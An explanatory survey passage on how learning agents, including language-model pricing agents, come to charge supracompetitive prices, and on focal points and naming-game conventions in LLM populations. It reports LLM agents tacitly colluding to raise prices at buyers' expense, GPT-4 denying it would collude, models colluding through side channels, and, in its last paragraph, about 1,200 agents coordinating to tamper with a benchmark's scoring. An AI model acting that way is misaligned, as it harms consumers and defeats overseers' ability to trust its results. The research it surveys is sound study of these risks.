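Two agents may charge high prices because each has learned that the other will respond to a price cut in a way that makes it unprofitable, or because neither has discovered that a cut would be profitable. The economist Joseph Harrington uses the word "collusion" only when firms reward each other for keeping prices high and punish each other for cutting them. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning agents restricted output, which raises prices, and did so even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory. Such agents can't punish anyone, so their high prices probably resulted from a failure to learn.

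Calvano and colleagues ran the same kind of check and found that prices were close to competitive when their agents had no memory or cared little about the future. At γ = 0.35, the profit gain was 16 per cent, but rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price would by itself produce a gain of about 12 per cent.

Calvano and colleagues then took pairs of trained agents and forced one agent to make the most profitable short-term price cut for one period before letting it return to its learned policy. The other agent cut its price as well, and in most cases both returned to their earlier prices after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in over 95 per cent of cases and reduced the discounted profits of the agent that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average. After a small forced cut, both agents lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano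 and colleagues argue that this further drop makes sense as punishment but would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

The agents never learned grim trigger. An agent that is still exploring will eventually cut its price by accident, and two grim-trigger agents would then be stuck in a price war until exploration happened to lead them both back to high prices. The agents needed a way to resume high prices after such accidents.

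### Objections about time and exploration

With typical settings, agents needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues say that profits start to rise much earlier, and that a company could train its agent in a simulator. But when the researchers re-paired trained agents from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. The new pairs then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices.

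Other researchers argued that prices end up high because the agents fail to try other prices. A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it charged. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied *synchronous* updating, in which an agent also works out what every other price would have earned against its rival's actual price. Short-sighted agents that learned this way priced competitively. This result shows that the learning rule can produce high prices without any threat of punishment, though it doesn't directly contradict Calvano and colleagues, whose own short-sighted agents also priced near the competitive level. Hansen, Misra and Pai found high prices even with learning algorithms that cannot punish.

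*Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a theoretical account of how Q-learning firms can come to charge high prices. Their prices lock in when they stop experimenting, and these prices can be high either because the firms have not learned enough or because they punish price cuts.

### Testing trained agents without further learning

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of the same kind of agent, switched learning off and examined the policies directly. The forced price cut had the effect that Calvano and colleagues reported, and it was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But the other tests gave a different picture:

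1. *Forced price rises.* When the researchers raised one agent's price to the monopoly level, the other agent cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had found the same pattern earlier. This isn't decisive, since a grim-trigger agent also reacts to any departure.
2. *Other starting points.* In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. The return to high prices after a cut would therefore have followed any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had noticed this too, but saw it as a robust way of restarting cooperation.
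3. *A partner that really punishes.* The researchers paired each agent with a grim-trigger program that began at a high price. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the agents undercut it and set off a permanent price war.
4. *The best possible deviation.* Holding the partner's policy fixed, the researchers calculated the most profitable plan against it. It raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. In only one pair were both agents already playing a best response.

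A single price cut can lose money even when a longer plan would make money. After the cut, the agent returns to its old policy, which takes it through the price war. A longer plan can keep departing from that policy and exploit the partner's predictable reactions.

Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their sessions ended in an equilibrium and that the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that this calculation covered only single profitable changes at the prices the agents normally reached, so it would miss a plan that passes through unfamiliar situations. Training length also affects the gain from the best plan, which was 10.4 per cent in five pairs that they trained until the policies stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had.

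Most of these pairs were therefore not at a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Their responses discouraged the simplest price cut, but prices stayed high mainly because the agents stopped exploring before they found a better strategy. This evidence comes from agents that used small lookup tables in one simulated market, so agents built on neural networks might learn real threats.

The high prices also depended on the two agents having trained together. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, the average price fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. As in Hanabi, each agent had learned to work with the partner it trained with.

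### Agents that test their beliefs

A different learning rule could avoid these mistakes and still lead to high prices. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, designed one for games that players play once, and Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, extended it to repeated games. Learning proceeds in long blocks of play:

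1. Each agent has a belief about the others' policies. It plays a nearly exact best response to this belief throughout the block and records what it observes.
2. At the end of the block, the agent may run a statistical test of whether its belief fits the observations.
3. If the test rejects the belief, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it, but sometimes explores by drawing a new one anyway.
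4. The agent switches to a nearly exact best response to its current belief.

The tests remove outcomes in which agents are wrong about each other. When all agents have accurate beliefs and respond well to them, they are close to a Nash equilibrium. Exploration then determines which equilibrium lasts. An agent whose belief has passed the test explores with probability ξ^(*f*(*V*)), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1, *V* is the payoff the agent expects and *f* is an increasing function with positive values, so agents that expect higher payoffs explore less.

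The asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky shows the effect. The players get (4, 1) if both pick Bach and (2, 2) if both pick Stravinsky. Let *f*(*V*) = *V* and ξ = 0.1. When both pick Bach, player 1 explores after 0.01 per cent of tests and player 2 after 10 per cent, so someone explores after about ten rounds of testing on average. When both pick Stravinsky, each player explores after 1 per cent of tests, so someone explores after about 50 rounds on average. If ξ is 0.01, these averages rise to 100 and 5,000 rounds. The player with the lowest payoff is the most likely to disrupt an outcome, and accounts for a larger share of the risk as exploration becomes rarer.

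When exploration and testing errors are very rare, the agents spend almost all their time in the stochastically stable outcomes. Wang and Wu prove that these are the approximate equilibria with the highest minimum of *f*(*V*) across the agents. If all agents use the same *f*, the process maximises the payoff of the worst-off player. Designers might choose this as a welfare function, but here no one programs it in or compares the players' payoffs. In the stag hunt, the process selects joint hunting, where the lowest payoff is 4, over joint safety, where it is 2. Young's model selected joint safety because its mistakes did not become rarer when players earned more.

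A designer can also steer the process toward one player's preferred equilibrium by making that player harder to satisfy. If player 1 uses *f*(*V*) = *V*/8, it explores more than player 2 at every equilibrium of the game above, and the process selects Bach, the equilibrium player 1 likes best.

### When this process leads to collusion

Wang and Wu apply their result to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. In this setting, called *Cournot competition*, the market price falls as total output rises, so firms collude by producing less. Apart from technical assumptions, the theorem requires that:

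- some combination of outputs gives every firm more profit than the one-period equilibrium does;
- the firms are patient enough;
- they remember enough past periods;
- they observe each other's output accurately enough, so that errors rarely reach half the gap between neighbouring output levels;
- they share the same *f*, and the other learning settings suit the game.

In every stochastically stable outcome, every firm then earns more than the least profitable firm does in the one-period equilibrium. If the firms are identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest level possible when all firms produce the same output, which is normally the monopoly level.

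The proof constructs an equilibrium that gives every firm more than competition does, so a process that maximises the lowest payoff will not settle on competition. In this equilibrium, the firms restrict output, but after any sign that one of them has departed from the plan, they all produce competitive quantities for a fixed number of periods. In the pricing example, the most profitable cut from a price of 6 gains a firm 4.5 once, and each period of price war costs it 4, so a price war of two periods would deter very patient firms. More memory never lowers the minimum payoff that the agents expect at the selected outcomes, since they can always ignore the older observations.

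These agents would be colluding in Harrington's sense, because cutting prices or raising output really would be unprofitable. But the theorem describes the very long run, and even in the small example above, an outcome could last for thousands of tests. The agents also need to know the game's payoffs, start and end their blocks of play together, and replay the game from the beginning to collect data. Wang and Wu acknowledge that the number of situations grows quickly with memory. The theorem is therefore better evidence of what a learning rule can select than of what pricing software will do.

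### Language models as pricing agents

Language models can raise prices without hundreds of thousands of practice periods. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. It had no information about the demand formula and was not told that its rival was a computer program. The agents consistently reached prices above the competitive level, as did agents using GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

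Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. Both versions asked the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. One added that it should "not take actions which undermine profitability", and the other that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Across 21 runs of each, the first version led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits near the monopoly level. Agents given the first version could already state, when asked, that lower prices usually sell more. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) therefore attributes the difference to how the wording leads the model to frame its situation.

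Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' notes affected their prices. They returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, which is the monopoly price minus cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Concern about price wars is therefore one cause of the high prices, though each replacement also erased the agent's other notes.

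The evidence that these agents actually punish price cuts is weaker. After a rival's price fell by 1, an agent with the first prompt lowered its own price in the next period by about 0.10 on average, and an agent with the second by 0.02. Suppose a firm in the two-firm example cut its price from 6 to 4.5 for one period and then returned to 6. It would gain 4.5 from the cut and lose less than 2 in later profits, even if its rival gave the stronger response and that response faded at the rate Fish and colleagues estimated. These averages come from ordinary price movements, so the response to a large cut may be stronger. But even if a rival would not start a price war, an agent that expects one may keep its price high.

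Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, examined how much this depends on the agents being alike. Most of their agents used the open model DeepSeek-R1, and the prompt set how far ahead each agent should look:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
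| One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

High prices were harder to sustain when sellers differed in patience, data or learning method, but not when their models differed in size. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers reached higher prices than two but took longer. An explicit instruction to avoid collusion brought prices close to cost.

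In these experiments the agents could communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

### What the buyers lose

In the two-firm example, buyers purchase 16 units when both firms charge 4 and 12 when both charge 6. At the higher price, buyers pay 24 more for the 12 units they still buy and lose another 4 in value from the units they no longer buy. Together the firms gain 8, so buyers and firms combined are worse off by 20.

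Most of the methods that help agents reach a better equilibrium would make this worse, because they count only the players' rewards. For the two firms, charging 6 is Pareto-optimal and has the highest sum, minimum and product of profits. Prosocial agents that weighted each other's profits as much as their own would choose the monopoly price. An engineer who included the buyers' losses in the sum would choose a much lower price, but a firm has little reason to train its agent that way.

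Separately trained agents' failure to coordinate is a problem in driving but an advantage in pricing, where coordination raises prices. Keppo and colleagues suggest that competition authorities encourage variety among pricing algorithms and restrict data-sharing between competitors. They also cite research by Stephanie Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only when all local competitors had adopted it. Replacing one firm's agent could break up a learned arrangement, but the re-paired Q-learners recovered much of their extra profit when they continued to learn. A supplier that trained several competitors' agents together could also keep them coordinated from the start.

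Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager. Asking the program whether it would collude would not be enough. GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller to do so.

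## Language-model agents: focal points and naming games

A Q-learning agent starts with no preference among prices, so its conventions come from practice with its partners. A language model has already learned from human writing that some cities, numbers and days of the week stand out more than others. Two models may therefore choose the same option without communicating or practising together, as many of Schelling's students did when they named Grand Central Terminal. If all the options have the same payoff, only the models' training and the wording of the question can explain the match.

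### Choosing the same answer without practice

Researchers measure this kind of agreement with the *coordination index*, the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If *m*ⱼ of *n* players chose option *j*, the index is the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). Suppose ten players choose among five days, and six pick Saturday, three Friday and one Monday. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw a first and a second player. In 6 × 5 = 30 of them both chose Saturday, and in 3 × 2 = 6 both chose Friday, so the index is 36/90 = 0.4. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives the *normalised* index, which is 2 here. Players who choose at random have a normalised index of 1 on average, and players who all choose the same option have an index of 5 here.

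Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, used this index to compare more than 20 models with people. The human answers came from a 2010 study in which Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues put 14 multiple-choice questions to participants in Amsterdam and another 14 to participants in Nottingham. The instructions were to pick any option, to guess a partner's pick, or to match a partner. Aharon and colleagues gave each model every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. These are the average normalised scores for people and for two families of models:

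| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick any option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, match, with "culture" prompt | – | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick any option | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, match, with "culture" prompt | – | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The models agreed with each other far more than people did when neither group had been asked to agree. Trying to match increased agreement much more among people than among the models, which closed most of the gap.

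The models looked worse when Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of three families, the third of which was OpenAI's GPT-oss. The mixed group did about as well as people in Amsterdam, but people in Nottingham clearly did better than it at guessing and matching. One likely reason is that the families had settled on different answers to some questions, as separate self-play runs do, though the GPT-oss models may also have matched one another less often.

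People often relied on cues that the models missed. When asked to match on a time of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, the most common human choice was 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When the options were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people matched on money, while the models most often chose chocolate.

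Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the GPT-oss models and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes reduced it. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. If two players do this with separately shuffled lists of five options, they match only one time in five.

The "culture" prompt told a model that it came from Amsterdam or Nottingham and that its partner was a person from the same city. With this prompt, even the mixed group matched or beat the human scores in both cities. On the time-of-the-week question, nearly all the answers became Saturday night, giving a score of 4.74 out of 5. The prompt could also mislead the larger GPT-oss model, which, with high reasoning effort, often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

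Models that match each other may still fail to match people. One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida and scored 2.88. When a prompt recommended the option most unlike the others, the models mostly chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and scored 2.86. The two groups coordinated about equally well, but a person paired with a model would usually have failed to match. Aharon and colleagues also mixed human answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model. This lowered the score for matching by 0.87 in Nottingham and 0.54 in Amsterdam, compared with people alone. The culture prompt reduced these losses to 0.49 and 0.09.

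Focal points can also settle who gets what. In the *Bargaining Table* game, two players each assign every disc on a board to themselves or to the other player, without communicating. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Any assignment they fully agree on is an equilibrium, so there are many, and the players prefer different ones. They can coordinate by assigning each disc to the nearer player. The larger GPT-oss model behaved much like a program that follows this rule. Against recorded human choices, the model and its partner earned 61 points in total, compared with 66 for the rule-following program and its partner, 51 for two people, and 26 when one player was a program that claimed every disc.

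### Agreeing when it pays to differ

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked open-ended questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. These give a model no list whose order could distract it. They compared 16 models with 301 people and asked them to give any valid answer, to match another player, or to differ from another player. The figures are agreement rates, which they calculate in the same way as the coordination index:

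| | Any valid answer | Match | Differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. When they could name any positive number, the models said "1" in 5.8 per cent of answers, but when they had to match, they said it in 78.8 per cent, so their success at matching did not come only from giving their usual answers.

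When two players are trying to name different cities, one who picks at random from 100 will differ from any partner 99 per cent of the time. But two copies of a deterministic program give the same answer to the same prompt, so they always match, even when they are supposed to differ. Copies of Gemma 3 27B came close to this, giving the same answer 93 per cent of the time when the task was to differ.

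The models had other answers available. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, two copies agreed only 12 per cent of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced agreement under all three instructions, though not significantly. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy, or a person, made little difference on average.

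This weakness would matter in games like the coffee-shop game, where both players do best by going to different places. If two companies use the same model, their agents may turn up at the same shop.

### The naming game

Players who meet repeatedly can also learn from each other. The *naming game* shows how a group can come to share a word although its members only ever meet in pairs. In the version that most researchers use with language models, play proceeds as follows:

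1. A program draws two agents at random from the group.
2. Each agent chooses a word from the same short list without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds the two choices and the result to its memory, which holds only its last few meetings, often five.
5. The program draws another pair.

The prompt describes a game against one other player and does not mention a group. If agents 1 and 2 matched on "F", agents 3 and 4 matched on "J", and every agent then kept the word that had worked, the group would stay divided. The group can agree only if some agents switch words after meeting users of the other one.

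Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli ran this game with language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They used versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, and groups of each model came to share a convention. They also found *collective bias*, meaning that groups settled on some words more often than others even when agents tested alone had no preference.

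Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, examined this bias with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and the Qwen model QwQ-32B. The agents chose between pairs of words such as "her" and "his". With two words and five remembered meetings, an agent's memory can be in 1,365 states. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in every state, then used these probabilities to simulate groups without running the model again. Small groups usually agreed within a few *population rounds*, each of which has as many meetings as the group has members.

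### How a slight bias can decide the outcome

A simplified game shows how a group can be biased even when each agent's first choice is not. In the first round, each agent chooses word A or word B with equal probability, so a test of a single agent with an empty memory would find no bias. In every later round, each agent sees two choices drawn at random from the group's previous round. If the two match, it chooses the same word. If they differ, it chooses A with a probability of 55 per cent.

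If a share *x* of the group chose A in the last round, an agent sees two As with probability *x*² and one of each with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The expected share of A in the next round is therefore

*x*² + 0.55 × 2*x*(1 − *x*) = *x* + 0.1*x*(1 − *x*).

The last term is positive as long as both words are in use. In a very large group, the share of A rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent after one round and to 89 per cent after 20, and B eventually disappears. In a small group, an unlucky run of choices can eliminate A first. Chance averages out as the group grows while the bias remains, so A wins about 71 per cent of the time with 10 agents, 90 per cent with 24 and 99 per cent with 50.

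The groups that Flint and colleagues simulated behaved the same way. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63 per cent of runs ended at "African" in the smallest groups shown, rising to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent in larger ones. The group size at which the result became certain was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

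The way agents respond to mixed evidence can outweigh their first preference. If agents in the simplified game start by choosing B 60 per cent of the time, groups of 24 still settle on A about 84 per cent of the time. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For "her" and "his", the four models' first choices were nearly identical, yet Qwen and Phi groups tended towards "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups towards "his". An engineer who tests one agent with an empty memory could therefore predict the wrong convention.

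Agreeing on either word earns the same reward, so neither word is risk-dominant, unlike playing safe in the stag hunt. The basins of attraction depend on how the model responds to each possible memory. For some pairs of words, agreement on either one is stable in a large group, and the starting choices fall in the basin of the stronger word. For other pairs, agreement on the weaker word is unstable, and a few departures from it make the group switch to the stronger one.

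### Committed minorities

The 2025 study also added *committed* agents, which always use an alternative word whatever their partners do. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the group abandoned the established word.

The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depends on the same bias. Suppose everyone in the simplified game uses A, and a fraction *c* of the group then commits to B. Once few of the other agents still use A, their share is multiplied by about 1.1(1 − *c*) each round. A therefore dies out if *c* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If everyone starts with B instead, a single agent committed to A will eventually overturn it.

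Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) report in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that the fraction of committed agents needed in the 2025 study ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of 25 per cent. Some Llama 3.1 groups agreed on the weaker word and later switched to the stronger one without any committed agents.

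The threshold also depends on which word is established and which one replaces it. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues report that it can be low for a switch from one word to another and high for the reverse switch. A committed group too small to establish a word directly may therefore succeed by first moving the others to an intermediate word. Few of these detours reduce the total number of committed agents needed, but one that does would be enough for someone who wanted to manipulate a group.

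### Whether the models already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the 2025 study had observed conventions emerging spontaneously. They pointed out that after each successful match, the study's program removed every word except the matching one from an agent's stock, which made further matches on that word more likely regardless of what the model had learned.

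They also argued that the models might be repeating what they had read about such games (*data leakage*). They showed the study's prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but they were less reliable at predicting that play would converge on one word. If agents act on this knowledge, the result could look the same as a convention that emerges from their interactions.

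In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that narrowing the stock of words is a standard part of the naming game. This narrowing treats all words alike, so it can't explain why groups favour one of them. Later experiments also weaken the objection. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) offered agents all ten letters at every meeting, and most of the letters still fell out of use.

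To check for data leakage, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered one opponent. Their advice to repeat a successful choice makes sense with one partner, but it would keep a group divided if everyone followed it strictly. It would also prevent a committed minority from overturning an established word. Even if an agent knows that a coordination game ends in agreement, it cannot infer from that which word the group will adopt.

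This reply is convincing about which word wins, but less so about why the agents coordinate at all. A model could have learned from textbooks to copy what most of its recent partners did, and a group of such models could show agreement, collective bias and tipping. The prompt may also have produced some of this behaviour, since it included an instruction to think step by step and a statement that examining the history was important. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note that people can have a similar advantage, because economics students reach equilibrium more often in coordination games.

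Some of these explanations predict different choices. Suppose an agent matched on "F" in its last meeting, but its four partners before that all chose "J". An agent that repeats its last success will choose "F", and one that responds to its partners' overall habits will choose "J". Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared two learning rules that differ in a similar way. *Fictitious play*, like the belief model in the stag hunt, responds to how often partners have made each choice. The other rule favours choices that have earned the agent the most. Fictitious play predicted the agents' choices better, which counts against a simple script of repeating whatever worked. This result does not show where the models learned to respond this way.

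Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing for recall directly by inventing a game that no model could have read about, or by controlling the training data. They doubt that disguising the words would be enough, because a model can recognise the game from its structure. Another test would keep the record of past choices but remove the payoffs and the description of a game. If the agents still chose the same words, recognising the game could not be the reason. Removing only the advice to examine the history would show how much of the result depends on that advice.

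### When a listener accepts a word

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied an older form of the naming game, in which one agent speaks and the other listens. Each agent keeps a list of words. The speaker offers one from its list, and a language model decides whether the listener says yes or no. If the listener says yes, both agents forget every other word. Otherwise, the listener adds the word to its list unless it is already there.

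Two numbers describe a listener. Write π for the probability that it says yes to a word already on its list, and φ for the probability that it says yes to a new one. When only two words remain in a large group and one is slightly ahead, De Nobili and colleagues show that its lead grows if

3π − 2φ > 1.

In the original game, listeners accept every word they know and no new ones, so the left side is 3 and one word soon takes over. If listeners accept every word, known or new, the left side is exactly 1. Each agent then copies the last speaker, and neither word has an advantage. If listeners never accept new words, they must accept familiar ones more than a third of the time for one word to take over.

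The three models that De Nobili and colleagues tested, in groups of up to 150, differed widely. Mistral 7B behaved much like the original game at every temperature. Llama 3.1 8B often accepted new words at high temperatures, which slowed agreement. Phi-3 14B rarely accepted new words but also rejected many familiar ones. At Phi-3's lowest temperature, a group of 150 had not agreed after 175,000 meetings, and its agents had each accumulated more than 30 words. At its highest temperature, Phi-3 accepted familiar words only about 30 per cent of the time, slightly below the threshold, but the groups still agreed. The threshold is exact only for very large groups, and in smaller ones chance can lead the agents to settle on one word.

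The prompt's wording may explain some of these differences. It gave the listener its list and asked, "Do we add *w* to the list?", where *w* was the proposed word. If the word is already on the list, "no" is a sensible answer, but the program treated that answer as a failure to agree. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings could change both rates, but they did not test any.

### Networks, memory and divided groups

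The experiments so far let any agent meet any other, but agents in actual use often deal with a limited set of partners. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks in which each agent had three neighbours. Four networks mixed the agents well. The other four, which they call centralised, had tighter clusters or longer paths between agents. An agent remembered its last two, five or ten meetings, and each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 meetings.

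The number of letters in use fell quickly, and half the runs had three or fewer left after about 200 meetings. But only a minority had reached a single letter by 400 meetings, and the clustered networks still had more letters in use at the end. Agents in a cluster can agree with one another while the group as a whole remains divided.

Such a division can be a Nash equilibrium. Consider an agent at the edge of a cluster, with two neighbours who use "F" and one who uses "J". If it meets all three equally often, choosing "F" earns an average of (100 + 100 − 50)/3 = 50 points and choosing "J" earns an average of zero, so the agent does best to stay with "F". An agent across the boundary with two "J" neighbours and one "F" neighbour likewise has no reason to switch. In a group where everyone meets everyone, all agents see roughly the same mixture of words, so a division is much harder to sustain.

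Longer memory made agreement harder. Old meetings keep influencing an agent after its neighbours have changed their choices. In the well-mixed networks, the rate at which agents matched at the end of a run fell from 99.6 per cent when they remembered two meetings to 85.2 per cent when they remembered ten. In the clustered networks, it fell less, from 94.2 to 89.1 per cent.

Increasing memory from two to ten also raised the number of meetings before the number of letters stopped changing from 419 to 615 in well-mixed networks, but lowered it from 926 to 190 in clustered ones. With the longer memory, the clustered groups settled sooner because each neighbourhood quickly confirmed its own letter, so choosing a design by speed alone would favour the one that left the group most divided. Agents that linked different parts of a network matched less often than their peers because they kept meeting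 users of different letters.

Passaro and colleagues studied much larger groups, of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using the response tables that Flint and colleagues had recorded for their four models. They compared three kinds of random network with groups in which any two agents could meet. Groups on the networks usually took longer to agree, up to 12 times as long when each agent had only four neighbours, but nearly all of them did agree. These networks had no built-in clusters, the agents chose between two words instead of ten, and the runs could last for 100,000 population rounds. Any of these differences could explain why the groups in this study divided less often.

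The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair in which the agents always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he" was one of the exceptions. "She" won 95 per cent of runs when 1,000 agents could all meet one another, and every run in larger groups. When each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000.

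For two word pairs, large groups of Llama agents never agreed on a word when any two agents could meet. With "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, so the group kept using both. With "old" and "young", giving each agent four fixed neighbours made every group agree. The effect disappeared when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before each meeting, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly. Lasting neighbourhoods can therefore help a group agree as well as divide it.

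A group can also be too large to reach agreement. De Nobili and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia, in which agents agreed on one of two options only when the group was smaller than a limit that depended on the model. Those agents could see the whole group's choices.

A network can also make it easier for committed agents to overturn a convention. Passaro and colleagues tested a network in which a few agents, the *hubs*, had many more neighbours than the rest. The median fraction needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent when the committed agents were hubs, 16 per cent when their positions were random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest neighbours. With random positions, overturning the stronger word in a Phi-4 group took 13 per cent when each agent had four neighbours, compared with 29 per cent when everyone could meet. For Llama,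 however, the fraction was higher on the network, at 31 per cent compared with 24 per cent when everyone could meet.

In the studies of size and networks, each simulated group contained copies of only one model, and none of those models was newer than early 2025. Agents from several companies would probably agree less often at first, since different models matched less often than copies of one model in the study by Ballestero and colleagues. Real agents can also exchange more than single words. Passaro and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and coordinated to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were working on.
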